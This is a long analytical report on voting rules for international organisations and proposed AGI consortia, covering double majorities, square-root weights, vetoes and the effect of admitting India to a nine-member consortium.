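|---|---|---|---|
| International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lends to governments | 16.05% | 60% of members with 85% of votes | Yes |
| International Finance Corporation, which invests in companies | 16.96% | 60% of members with 85% of votes | Yes |
| International Development Association, which supports the poorest countries | 9.56% | 60% of members with 80% of votes | No |

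All three organisations count members as well as votes, but the United States has no veto in the International Development Association, where the quota is lower and the American share of the votes is smaller. The members of the other two could end the American veto by lowering the quota to 80% of the votes, because blocking an amendment would then take more than 20%. Removing the requirement for a majority of members would leave the veto in place and make it easier for large shareholders to amend the charter without the support of poorer countries.

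The United States already needs partners to block some other decisions. According to Forethought, increasing the number of directors at the Bank for Reconstruction and Development requires 80% of the votes, and increasing its capital requires 75%. To block these decisions, the United States would need partners with more than 3.95% and 8.95% of the votes, respectively. The claim that it has a veto at the World Bank is therefore too broad. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) more carefully limits the claim to some major policy decisions.

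The IMF has a similar rule for amending its charter. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, an amendment needs three-fifths of the members (115 of 191), together holding 85% of the votes. The United States can block an amendment by itself, while small members can block one by number only if at least 77 of them refuse.

Ordinary IMF decisions require a majority of votes, but not of members. The nine largest members have 50.3% of the votes and could in principle outvote the other 182. Petróczy describes a proposal by Rapkin and Strand to require a majority of members as well. The nine would then need 87 more countries to pass a decision. The United States would still have a veto over special decisions, however, if these continued to require 85% of the votes.

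The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, applies a double majority more generally. Its Council tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs 60% of the participating states and 60% of total contributions. Costa and colleagues suggested the same percentages for the EU, with population in place of money. A donor can block a decision alone only if it has supplied more than 40% of the contributions, so a country that paid a third of the money would need a partner. Recipient countries can block a decision if more than 40% of the participants side with them, so donors cannot decide everything among themselves.

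The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, protects economic interests without weighting votes by money. Each member of its Council has one vote, but the Council is divided into four *chambers*, or groups of states with similar interests: large consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in mining, major exporters, and developing countries. Under the 1994 agreement that created this system, a substantive decision normally needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it.

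The investors', consumers' and exporters' chambers have four members each, so three members of a chamber can block a decision together but one cannot. A large economy gets a seat in a small group with a veto, which is worth much more than one vote out of 36 but less than a veto of its own. Forethought notes one important exception. Distributing the benefits from mining requires the agreement of the whole Council, so any Council member can block it alone.

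### Limiting the power to pass without removing the veto

A small example shows what a count of members can and cannot do. Suppose five states finance a project, and each state's share of the votes equals its share of the cost. The largest pays 60% and the other four pay 10% each. A decision needs 60% of the votes.

Under this rule the largest payer can pass any proposal alone, and the other four members cannot pass anything without it because they have only 40% of the votes between them. If the treaty also requires the support of at least three of the five members, the largest payer needs two partners to pass a proposal, and any three of the others can block one. The largest payer still has a veto, because the other four still have 40% of the votes.

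Three changes would each remove the veto while keeping the count of members:

- A cap of 40% on any member's votes, with the excess shared equally among the others, would give the other four 60%.
- A quota of 40% of the votes would be within reach of the other four as they are.
- A blocking floor of two members would let a proposal pass if only one member opposed it.

In this example, all three have the same effect. They let the four smaller members together pass a proposal that the largest payer opposes, and they change no other result.

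| Rule | Winning coalitions out of 32 | Largest payer's power to prevent | Largest payer's power to initiate | Voting power of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of votes | 16 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The same, with at least three members | 11 | 100% | 52% | 3/16 |
| The same, with the cap, the lower quota or the floor | 12 | 83% | 50% | 1/4 |

Counting members as well as money nearly halves the largest payer's power to initiate action but does not affect its power to prevent it. Then removing the largest payer's veto reduces its power only a little by these measures, since it loses only when all four other members unite against it. A state worried about being forced into a dangerous decision may still care a great deal about that one case.

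If the cap were 50% instead of 40%, the other four would have 50% of the votes, less than the 60% they need, and the veto would remain. A cap removes a veto only if it is no higher than the total vote minus the quota. Intelsat's 40% cap did not meet this condition, so the board also needed the rule that all but three governors could decide.

The three remedies also have different effects if contributions change. Suppose the largest payer's share rises to 70%, leaving the other four with 7.5% each. Under the lower quota, those four would have 30% of the votes and need 40%, so the largest payer would regain its veto. The cap would still give them 60%, and the floor would still prevent one member from blocking alone. Drafters who expect one state's share to grow therefore cannot rely on a fixed quota that is low enough when the members sign.

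## Voting rules in proposals for an AGI consortium

Published proposals for an AGI consortium either tie votes to money or leave the voting rule unspecified. None of those described here weights votes by population or its square root. Forethought's proposal, the most specific, comes closest by allocating 5% of the consortium's equity according to population.

An early proposal, from 2023, was the Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the world's only AGI project. *Taking control* (2023) promises "democratic oversight" of it, with world leaders and AI experts deciding when further innovation is safe. Very different voting rules could fit that description. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined, the United States would have 0.5% of the votes under one vote per state and about 4% under votes proportional to population. Later authors have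 mostly either started from what the United States might accept or left the country out.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Its author published it in January as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Other governments and large companies could buy equity later.

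Votes follow equity, and the founders invest in proportion to their shares:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Governments only |

A country is in good standing if, among other things, it has stopped training frontier models outside the project. Countries in good standing share the 10% of equity, with half split equally and half divided by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity and Malta less than 0.03%. Non-members probably could not vote with these shares, because the draft treaty in the appendix lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership.

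Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders, which makes this a double majority of money and members that counts only the founders as members. The draft treaty classes these decisions as major:

- which company develops the AGI
- constraints on the *model spec*, the document that sets out how the AI should behave, for example to stop it from being loyal to a single country or person
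- when to deploy a model, and when to release its trained parameters
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a would-be member that is willing to pay and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amending the treaty and enforcing the project's agreements

Forethought proposes giving the United States a majority mainly because it considers this feasible. The country already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States controls anyway. A majority holder can also decide quickly. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. It concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the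 world's population. A footnote to the 52% figure defends it as possibly the best feasible option, assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence.

Nobody can test that assumption before negotiations begin, but 52% is modest compared with the 93% of votes the United States would have if a G7 consortium weighted votes by AI computing capacity. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts US capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the combined capacity of the other G7 countries at 79,000.

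### Who could pass and who could block

The United States could decide every routine matter alone, since everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. The budget and the start of a new training run are not on the list of major decisions, so they would apparently be routine. Under Intelsat's first agreement, by contrast, the budget needed allied votes. The draft treaty does limit American discretion over development by requiring two-thirds of the votes for a responsible scaling policy, which would normally set safety conditions for building more capable models.

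The United States has a veto on major decisions because the other members cannot reach two-thirds of the votes without it. Major decisions also need the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four can block one. The four chip-supplying countries could do this together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The five English-speaking founders would need at least one chip supplier to reach six.

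In this count, New Zealand has the same weight as Germany. However, Forethought gives seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and it does not specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. An equal split would give each about 1.9%. A split by population would give New Zealand about 0.2% and the Netherlands about 0.6%, so neither would get a seat. The treaty would then need another way for them to give or refuse their agreement as founders.

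Governments that joined later would have little power. The nine founders have 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds, leaving everyone else with 33%, just under the share needed to block a decision. China could buy all the equity on sale, win the support of every other non-founder, and still not be able to stop a decision the founders agreed on.

Later members would matter when the founders disagreed. Suppose governments hold all the equity, all of it carries votes, and the eight smaller founders have equal shares. The United States and five other founders would be enough by number, but would have only 61.4% of the votes. They would also need the votes of either all three remaining founders or later members holding another 5.3%. A single smaller founder could therefore make later members' votes necessary by refusing, but could not block the decision by itself.

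*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls, gives a reason to expect large states to insist on a veto. If states updated the rules for such chips by majority or supermajority, a coalition could adopt rules that slowed down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. Any major state would therefore want enough votes to block new rules alone. The paper puts this at n − k votes when k of n are needed to pass, although blocking takes n − k + 1. But the paper also notes that the power to overrule a single state could help prevent a concentration of power, and that states might accept it if they did not know which of them it would be used against.

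The American veto would also cover enforcement of the project's agreements, which is a major decision. The United States could therefore block any action against itself, since the draft treaty does not bar an accused member from voting. Four founders could also block action against one of them. A treaty could avoid this by excluding the accused state from the vote and calculating the thresholds without it.

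A veto on deployment stops a model from being deployed, but a veto on constraints could let the project go ahead without them. In the main text of the proposal, the major decision is the choice of alignment targets, meaning the fundamental parts of the model spec. In the draft treaty, it is the constraints on the model spec. Under the treaty's wording, a member that wanted no constraints could block them, and the rest of the model spec might then count as a routine matter for the United States to settle. Drafters could prevent this by prohibiting training or deployment until the members had approved the constraints.

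### Equity without votes

Forethought states that the United States gets 52% of the votes, but also that companies and individuals who buy equity get none. If they buy a large part of the 23% on sale, fewer votes remain and the American share of them rises. The uncertainty about the 10% for countries in good standing has a similar effect:

| Who holds the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of votes | Two-thirds alone? |
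|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52 of 100 (52.0%) | No |
| Governments | No | 52 of 90 (57.8%) | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | Yes |

The last two rows also describe the start of the project, because under Forethought's proposal the 23% would be sold in stages to pay for successive training runs. Until governments had bought some of it, the United States would hold more than two-thirds of the votes.

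The American share falls below two-thirds only if other holders have more than 26 points of voting equity. The eight smaller founders have 15. Governments must buy a little over 1 of the 23 points on sale if the 10% carries votes, and more than 11, almost half, if it does not. The timing of sales is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could perhaps keep its two-thirds for longer by delaying them.

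While the United States had two-thirds of the votes, the only constraint on it would be that a major decision also needed the support of any five of the other eight founders. Governments that joined later would have no influence, because their votes could not change a routine or major decision and they would not count as founders. They would be paying for votes that gave them no power, which was almost Luxembourg's position in 1958.

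The draft treaty in the appendix, however, requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, with no count of founders. As worded, it would let the United States choose the developer, deploy a model, release its parameters and amend the treaty without any other country's support, at least until governments had bought enough equity. This is probably an oversight, because the author wants "meaningful constraints on US power" for the most important decisions. Adopting the draft unchanged would defeat one of the proposal's general aims, which is that no single country should end up in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

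The simplest remedy is to put the count of founders into the treaty, where it would apply regardless of who bought the equity. Drafters could also measure the two-thirds threshold against all equity, including non-voting equity. The United States would then always have 52%, which is enough to decide routine matters alone, but it would need partners for major decisions.

A drawback of measuring against all equity is that equity without votes would have the same effect as a vote against, as an abstention does in the EU Council. If companies held the full 23% and the 10% carried no votes, only 67% of the equity could be voted in favour of a major decision, which would need 66.7%. Any founder with more than about a third of a percentage point could block it, so with equal shares, each of the nine founders would have a veto.

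Forethought describes the treaty as an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The voting rule might therefore apply during the period when it matters most, since members would use it to choose the model spec and decide on the first deployments. The United States could veto amendments to the rule for as long as it was in force.

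### Consortia without the United States

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European project that does not include the United States. Members of the EU and the European Economic Area would found it with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. If all these countries joined, the project would have 33 members. It would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years.

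Each country would have one representative on a governing board. Votes could be "partly weighted" by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The proposal does not specify the size of that supermajority or how much of the weighting should depend on investment.

Those omissions affect who has a veto. Suppose one of the 33 members supplies 20% of the money. If the consortium divides half of all votes equally among members and the rest in proportion to investment, that member has 11.5% of the votes. If it divides only 5.5% equally, as the IMF does, the member has 19.1%. If decisions require 85% of the votes, the member has a veto only in the second case. If they require two-thirds, it has no veto in either case.

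The EU itself would be a main source of money under the funding plan, but the proposal would weight votes by each country's investment. It suggests only an optional seat for the European Commission, which would break ties. That seat would rarely matter, because exact ties are unlikely when votes have many different weights, and a tied vote has already failed where a decision needs a supermajority. The EU could therefore pay a large part of the cost and have almost no formal voting power, unless the treaty credited its money to the member states.

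For strategic decisions, including operational changes and the admission of members, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest separate supermajorities of the full members and of the founders, with the threshold to be negotiated later. The founders' vote is meant to protect the project's original mission from members that join later. It would have no effect at first, because all the full members would be founders. Forethought also counts the founders separately, but does so to restrain the largest shareholder.

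Two further features could shift power on the board. Each country's nominee would need supermajority approval, so a blocking minority could reject another country's choice. Members could also suspend a country's voting rights, or in extreme cases expel it, for serious breaches such as sharing technology without permission. The proposal cites Russia's veto at the UN as an example of what happens without such safeguards. If a suspended member's votes still counted towards the total, suspension would make every decision harder to pass.

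The European plan's board would decide only high-level matters, such as appointing the executive director, setting the terms of membership and making significant decisions to scale up or release models. Managers whom no single country controls would run the project from day to day, and private companies would advise but not vote. Forethought's proposal also keeps allies out of daily decisions, but leaves those decisions to the United States as majority shareholder.

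Abecassis and colleagues design a partnership for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They set no voting weights or quotas, to avoid pre-empting the founders' choices. They want states to oversee the partnership while giving its appointed managers freedom, and they want decisions made quickly, without the long searches for consensus that have slowed some earlier projects.

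The closest thing to a voting formula in the proposal for an AI partnership is a note on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members contribute in proportion. Members of the partnership could supply money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences and access in proportion to what they supply. But CERN does not weight votes by contribution, and Forethought's overview of voting structures lists it among the organisations that decide by unweighted majority. A partnership that copied CERN fully would therefore give larger contributors more access to the models but no more votes. Equal votes might be easier to accept without the United States or China, because no member would be so far ahead of the rest.

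### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI, instead of an organisation of states. People, funds and governments all over the world should be able to buy shares, probably in an American company. Votes would come with shares, so each state would have only the votes it bought. Bostrom is not strongly convinced of the idea and developed it partly so that others could compare it with the alternatives.

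His example has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He might restrict the 10-vote and 1,000-vote shares to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and reserve the 1,000-vote shares for key parties. He also mentions a limit on how much any one country could buy, such as 20%.

Voting power could differ widely from ownership. Suppose, as an illustration, that one share in every thousand carries 1,000 votes and the rest carry one each. The holders of that 0.1% would have just over half of the votes, while a government with 20% of the company in ordinary shares would have 10% of the votes. A limit on share ownership would therefore limit a country's votes only if it applied to votes as well.

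This weakens one of Bostrom's arguments for the model. He compares the distribution of ownership and influence using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, and at 0.96 for an American government project in which all Americans, and nobody else, had an equal stake. By this measure the company would be slightly less unequal if influence followed ownership. But if the founders kept the 1,000-vote shares, control would remain concentrated even if profits were widely spread.

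If the company were American, the United States would also have power that did not depend on shares. Bostrom expects the government of the company's home country to regulate it, and that government could forbid the release of a model or halt development until the company met safety standards. A foreign government with 20% of the votes could only try to persuade other shareholders to stop a deployment. Foreign governments could still restrict the company's products in their own markets, and might be able to seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke its commitments.

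## A nine-member consortium under each formula

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 760 million people, 340 million of whom live in the United States. The results below are original calculations based on World Bank (2026) population figures for 2024. For each rule, they cover all 512 ways the nine members could split into supporters and opponents, with abstentions counted as opposition.

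| Member | Population (millions) | Share of population | Square root | Share of square-root weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340.0 | 44.7% | 18.44 | 25.5% |
| Japan | 124.0 | 16.3% | 11.13 | 15.4% |
| Germany | 83.5 | 11.0% | 9.14 | 12.6% |
| United Kingdom | 69.2 | 9.1% | 8.32 | 11.5% |
| South Korea | 51.8 | 6.8% | 7.19 | 9.9% |
| Canada | 41.3 | 5.4% | 6.43 | 8.9% |
| Australia | 27.2 | 3.6% | 5.22 | 7.2% |
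| Netherlands | 18.0 | 2.4% | 4.24 | 5.9% |
| New Zealand | 5.3 | 0.7% | 2.30 | 3.2% |
| Total | 760.3 | 100% | 72.41 | 100% |

### The EU's double majority

Under the EU's percentages, a decision needs the support of at least five of the nine members (55% of nine is 4.95), representing at least 494.2 million people. The eight members other than the United States have 420.3 million people, or 55.3% of the population, so without a blocking floor the United States has a veto.

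To pass a decision, the United States needs at least four partners with a combined population of at least 154.2 million. There are 163 possible groups of four or more partners, but 13 of them have too few people. Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand, for example, have only 148.1 million. That leaves 150 winning coalitions, all of which include the United States.

The EU's formula for votes with only some members, in Article 238(3), requires a blocking minority of at least two members here, because the United States alone has more than 35% of the population. This changes one result out of 512 by letting the other eight members pass a decision that only the United States opposes. The United States needs one partner to block a decision, and New Zealand would be enough.

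A fixed minimum of four blocking members, as in the full EU Council, changes much more. Any six members can then pass a decision, whatever their populations, because at most three oppose it. Population matters only when exactly five members are in favour. Those five must have at least 65% of the population, which is impossible without the United States because the five largest other members have only 48.6%.

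There are 188 winning coalitions, 130 with six or more members and 58 with five. To count the coalitions in which a member is decisive, Słomczyński and Życzkowski double the number of winning coalitions that contain it and subtract the total number of winning coalitions. The United States belongs to 151 of the 188, so it is decisive in 2 × 151 − 188 = 114 of them, or 61%. It needs three partners to block a decision.

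Small differences in population data can change the number of winning coalitions. The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand together have 64.9% of the population, just short of the 65% threshold. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates the American population at 342.6 million in July 2026. If drafters used that figure and left the others at their 2024 values, the five would pass the threshold and there would be 189 winning coalitions. The United Nations projection for 2025 is higher still, at 347 million, as reproduced in *Projections by countries* from the French demographic institute INED. A treaty should therefore name one source and one date for every member's population. None of these figures changes how many partners the United States needs to block a decision.

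All of this assumes that an independent executive, like the European Commission, proposes the consortium's decisions. For most proposals from other sources, the European Union's treaty raises the members' threshold to 72% (seven of the nine) and sets no minimum size for a blocking minority. The United States would therefore have a veto again, and any three members could also block. Only 37 coalitions could win. Drafters can't work out the effect of copying the EU rule until they decide which body may make proposals.

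### Square-root weights

The square-root rule reduces the American weight from 44.7% to 25.5%. Using the totals in the table, the square root of 760.3 is 27.57, which is 38.1% of 72.41. The calculated quota is half the sum of 100% and 38.1%, or 69.0%. A group with more than 31.0% of the weight can block.

The United States is 5.5 percentage points short of that. The Netherlands, with 5.9%, or any larger member could make up the difference, but New Zealand, with 3.2%, could not. Of the 87 winning coalitions, 83 (95%) would fail without the United States. Only two winning coalitions exclude it: all eight other members, and all of them except New Zealand.

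The United States comes so close to a veto under this rule because the quota depends on the same weights. The formula sets the quota at one half plus the standard deviation of the total, which is large in a small body because a few members switching sides can change the total a great deal. With nine members of equal population, the quota would be 66.7%. The size of the United States raises it to 69.0%, because one heavy vote makes the total more variable.

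Under the square-root formula, Germany would have about 10% of the voting weight in the EU and would need partners with another 28% to block a proposal. The United States would have more weight in the consortium and face a lower blocking threshold, but it would need a population of about 533 million to block alone if the other eight populations stayed the same.

The match between power and weight is also rougher than in the EU. The United States would have 24.3% of the voting power with 25.5% of the weight, and Japan would have 16.7% with 15.4%. These differences are small enough to accept, but because of them, drafters who prefer a quota that makes blocking harder have little reason to insist on 69.0%.

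A quota of 61.6%, which suits today's EU, would raise the blocking threshold to 38.4%. The United States could then block with Japan alone, but not with Germany, because their combined 38.1% would fall just short. It could also block with any two partners, except New Zealand paired with Canada, Australia or the Netherlands. The number of winning coalitions would rise to 148, and the United States would be needed in 85% of them.

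If the drafters wanted the United States to always need at least two partners, they could set the quota at 59%. Any quota above 74.5% would give the United States a veto. The choice of quota therefore matters much more here than in the EU, where Machover found a wide range of quotas almost equally fair.

### Equal votes, the 52% rule and the results together

With one vote per state and a simple majority, it takes five of the nine members to pass or block a decision. The United States has 11.1% of the votes and the same power as New Zealand. A two-thirds quota would let any six members pass a decision and any four block one.

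Forethought would count founders equally for one technical safeguard. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models' trained parameters, divide them among the founders, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Of the 130 coalitions large enough to do this, 37 exclude the United States. Those coalitions could decrypt a model but could not pass a decision to deploy it.

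Under Forethought's 52% equity rule, the United States has 77.6% of the votes if only the nine founders vote, and it can decide routine matters alone. On major decisions, it can block a proposal by itself but needs the support of five partners to pass one, so there are 93 winning coalitions.

| Rule | US share of votes or population | Partners the US needs to block | Fewest partners it needs to pass | Coalitions that win | Winning coalitions that need the US |
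|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; simple majority | 11.1% | 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 27% |
| One state, one vote; two-thirds | 11.1% | 3 | 5 | 25.4% | 43% |
| EU double majority, no floor | 44.7% | 0 | 4 | 29.3% | 100% |
| The same, floor of two | 44.7% | 1 | 4 | 29.5% | 99% |
| The same, floor of four | 44.7% | 3 | 4 | 36.7% | 61% |
| Square-root weights, 69.0% quota | 25.5% | 1, except New Zealand | 4 | 17.0% | 95% |
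| Square-root weights, 61.6% quota | 25.5% | 1 if Japan, otherwise usually 2 | 3 | 28.9% | 85% |
| 52% equity rule, routine decisions | 77.6% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 100% |
| 52% equity rule, major decisions | 77.6% | 0 | 5 | 18.2% | 100% |

The share of votes is a poor guide to the rest of the table. The United States has a much larger share under the double majority than under the square-root rule, yet with a floor of four members it needs three partners to block instead of one. Because the floor is a number of members, no increase in the American population could reduce the number of partners it needs.

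Under the proposal to change the EU's thresholds to 60% of members and 60% of population, a decision would need six of the nine members. The United States would keep its veto because the other eight have only 55.3% of the population, and any five partners would give it enough people to reach 60%. The winning coalitions would therefore be the same 93 as for major decisions under Forethought's rule, even though that rule counts equity instead of population.

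New Zealand's vote would be decisive more often under the double majority than under the square-root rule. Under the double majority, it would decide the result in 18% of the ways the other members could divide if there is a floor of four, and in 9% if there is no floor. Under the square-root rule, the share would be 3.5% at the calculated quota and 5.5% at a quota of 61.6%. With equal votes and a simple majority, it would be 27%. A small member that cared only about how often its own vote was decisive might therefore prefer a double majority that gives the United States a veto to a square-root rule that does not.

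### Admitting India

India had 1,450.9 million people in 2024, according to the World Bank, almost twice as many as the nine founders combined. If it joined, it would have 65.6% of the consortium's population, and the American share would fall from 44.7% to 15.4%.

With ten members, the EU's 55% threshold requires six. India and any five others would have at least 65% of the population, while the other nine together would have only 34.4%. India would therefore have a veto if there were no floor, and the populations of the other nine would no longer affect any result. The American vote would be decisive in 13.7% of possible divisions, down from 58.6%, and New Zealand's would be decisive in the same share, up from 9.4%. Without India, it would take five members to block a proposal.

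India would pass the 65% population threshold by itself if it had more than about 1,412 million people. CEIC's *India Population* reports estimates from India's statistics ministry on both sides of that number, 1,408.0 million in March 2025 and 1,420.6 million in March 2026. If the consortium counted only population, crossing the threshold would let India pass every decision alone. Under a double majority, it would make no difference, because India would still need five partners, and any five would bring it past 65%.

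The floors would restrain India just as they restrain the United States in the nine-member case. Under the Article 238(3) formula, India would need one partner to block a decision. With a fixed floor of four, it would need three partners, and any seven members could pass a decision it opposed. The United States would need four partners to block under that rule, or three if one of them was India.

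Square-root weights would reduce India's share to 34.5%, about twice the American share of 16.7%. But the calculated quota would rise to 71.3%, so India could block a decision alone because it would hold more than 28.7% of the weight. The United States would need India or at least two other partners.

The square-root rule gives the newcomer a veto that the largest founder lacks. Any tenth member with more than about 958 million people would have such a veto, and only India and China are that large. Drafters could remove India's veto by setting the quota at 65% instead of following the formula. India would then need one partner to block a decision, but members' voting power would match their voting weights less closely.

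If votes were allocated by equity, India's population would have little effect on its voting power. As a later member, India would have the votes it bought, plus any that came with a small allocation by population. Admitting India would add more people to the consortium than admitting any other country, but it could leave the American veto unchanged. Whether this is a strength or a defect of the rule depends on what the votes are supposed to represent.

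### People, money or computing power

Weighting by population assumes that the people a decision affects are the ones who should count. This suits decisions about how a consortium shares the benefits of AI or which risks it imposes on the public. Population is also hard to manipulate, and using it does not reward a state for building more data centres. But population has little to do with who pays for the project or who could continue without it. India would have 65.6% of the people in a consortium whose existing members had supplied nearly all the equipment.

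Weighting votes by financial contribution suits decisions about budgets and the division of profits, and GDP gives a rough idea of what each member could contribute. StatisticsTimes' *GDP Indicators 2024* (2025) lists World Bank estimates of $29.2 trillion for the United States, $4.7 trillion for Germany and $4.0 trillion for Japan. The United States has about 60% of the nine founders' combined GDP, so votes proportional to GDP would let it pass decisions alone under a simple majority and block them at any quota above about 40%.

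When only founders vote, Forethought's rule gives the United States a larger share than its GDP alone would justify. If the founders divided their 67% of the equity in proportion to GDP, the United States would receive about 40% instead of 52%, and the other eight would together receive 27% instead of 15%.

The size of an economy also depends on how it is measured. India's economy, at $3.9 trillion, is about 13% as large as the American one at market exchange rates, but about 55% as large after adjusting for India's lower prices. Relative to the United States, India would therefore get about four times as much weight under a price-adjusted formula as under one based on market rates. Rankings can also change quickly. India's economy was slightly smaller than Japan's in the 2024 figures, but *World's largest economies in 2026* (Коваленко) reports projections based on IMF data that put it slightly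 ahead, at $4.5 trillion against $4.46 trillion.

Weighting votes by actual contributions avoids the choice between exchange rates, since the project can count the money it receives. But it also means a rich member can buy more votes. A cap on votes would limit this, though it would also weaken the incentive to contribute that justifies weighting by money.

Of the three, computing power most closely reflects a state's ability to build AGI alone. It also gives the leading state the strongest position, since the United States holds 93% of the computing power among the G7 countries. Weights based on computing power would be realistic because they would reflect the members' bargaining strength at the outset. That strength is a reason to expect a state to demand votes, but it does not show that the state would use them well or that the others owe them to it.

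A treaty would also have to specify whether to count chips on a member's territory, chips that its companies own anywhere, or chips that it has given to the project. Forethought would place half of the project's computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. If votes were based on where those chips are located, the United States would have 50%, enough to block a decision under simple majority but not to pass one alone. Counting the chips that American companies own would give a very different result.

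Counting chips toward voting weight would give members a reason to buy more of them, even if the consortium had been set up partly to slow a race for computing power. The figures would also need frequent revision as new chips made old ones less valuable, and inspectors would have to verify them inside data centres. Population figures need revision too, but a government cannot increase its population as quickly as its stock of chips.

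None of these weights reflects a member's importance to the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is a founder because of its place in that chain, yet it has only 2.4% of the nine members' population and about 2.5% of their GDP. Its leverage comes from being able to withhold equipment that others need. One way to represent this leverage is to use chambers, as the International Seabed Authority does. If the four chip-supplying founders formed a chamber whose majority could stop decisions on chips, any three could block a decision, but no single member could. This would give the Netherlands a real say in chip decisions without giving it extra weight in all the others.

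A rule can combine several weights, but each added test can create another veto. Suppose the ten members including India adopted both India's and the United States' preferred measures, requiring support from members with 65% of the population and 65% of GDP. India could block a decision through the population test, and the United States, with about 55% of the ten members' GDP, could block one through the GDP test.

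### Is there a case for the square root of money?

Weighting votes by the square root of contributions would reduce the American share from about 60% to 31%, if the nine members contributed in proportion to GDP. Penrose's argument does not support this rule, even though it looks like a natural compromise for a body financed mainly by one state. His argument relies on independent votes cancelling out, but one government controls a country's entire contribution. If each dollar carried one vote, the government would cast them all the same way, and the average-margin argument would lead to votes proportional to money.

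The argument could apply if thousands of private investors in each country voted separately and a national delegate then followed their majority. Even then, it would depend on the number of independent investors with equal stakes rather than the number of dollars, because a pension fund with a billion dollars would still be a single voter.

One argument for the rule is purely arithmetical. The square root of a contribution is the geometric mean of that contribution and one, so square-root weights lie midway, in proportional terms, between votes proportional to contributions and equal votes. Governments could reasonably agree to this compromise, but they could also distribute half of the votes equally and half by contribution, which would be easier to explain and would let them negotiate the split.

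The square root also weakens the incentive to contribute, since a member must pay four times as much to double its votes. And it rewards countries for staying separate. Germany and the Netherlands would together have about 35% more votes as two members than as one member paying the same total. That might be acceptable for established states, but a consortium that sold votes to other investors would have to stop them from splitting one investment among several holders.

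The square root would not remove the American veto either if the consortium also used the calculated quota. With contributions in proportion to GDP, that quota is 70.3%, so a member can block with more than 29.7% of the weight, and the United States has 31.4%. A two-thirds quota would remove the veto, because blocking would take more than 33.3%. The formula fails here because one member is too large relative to the rest, as with India's population.

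*Quadratic voting*, a method that the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, provides a better-founded link between votes and the square root of money. Voters buy votes on each question, and the total price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The number of votes is therefore the square root of the payment. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, voters tend to buy votes in proportion to how much they care about the result.

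This reasoning depends on members paying separately for each decision. A founding country's contribution to an AGI consortium would buy votes on every later question, including those the country barely cared about, and the amount would depend largely on national wealth. The United States might pay ten times as much as Canada without caring ten times as much about a particular release. A consortium could use quadratic voting for minor choices by giving every member the same budget of voting credits, but then votes would no longer depend on how much money each member had contributed.

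## Whether the leading state would join, comply and stay

The calculations for nine members assume that a state that loses a vote accepts the result. The United States might not, because it has most of the computing power and could continue alone. The EU Council has the best public record of how governments behave when they can lose a vote, although none of its members is as dominant.

### How often governments lose a vote

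Most EU Council decisions meet no opposition. *A year of Council votes* (von Ondarza, 2026) counts 97 public votes in the thirteen months to July 2026. Every government voted in favour in 52 (53.6%), and in another 19 some abstained but none voted against. At least one government voted against in the other 26, and two or more did in 14 of those.

Opposition used to be rarer. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) covers more than 1,300 public votes from the start of the Lisbon Treaty to September 2023. No government voted against in 83% of them, compared with 73% in the latest count. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the consultancy EUmatrix, reports a similar trend in over 1,700 decisions. The share with every government in favour fell from more than 70% in 2020–2022 to below 60% by early 2025.

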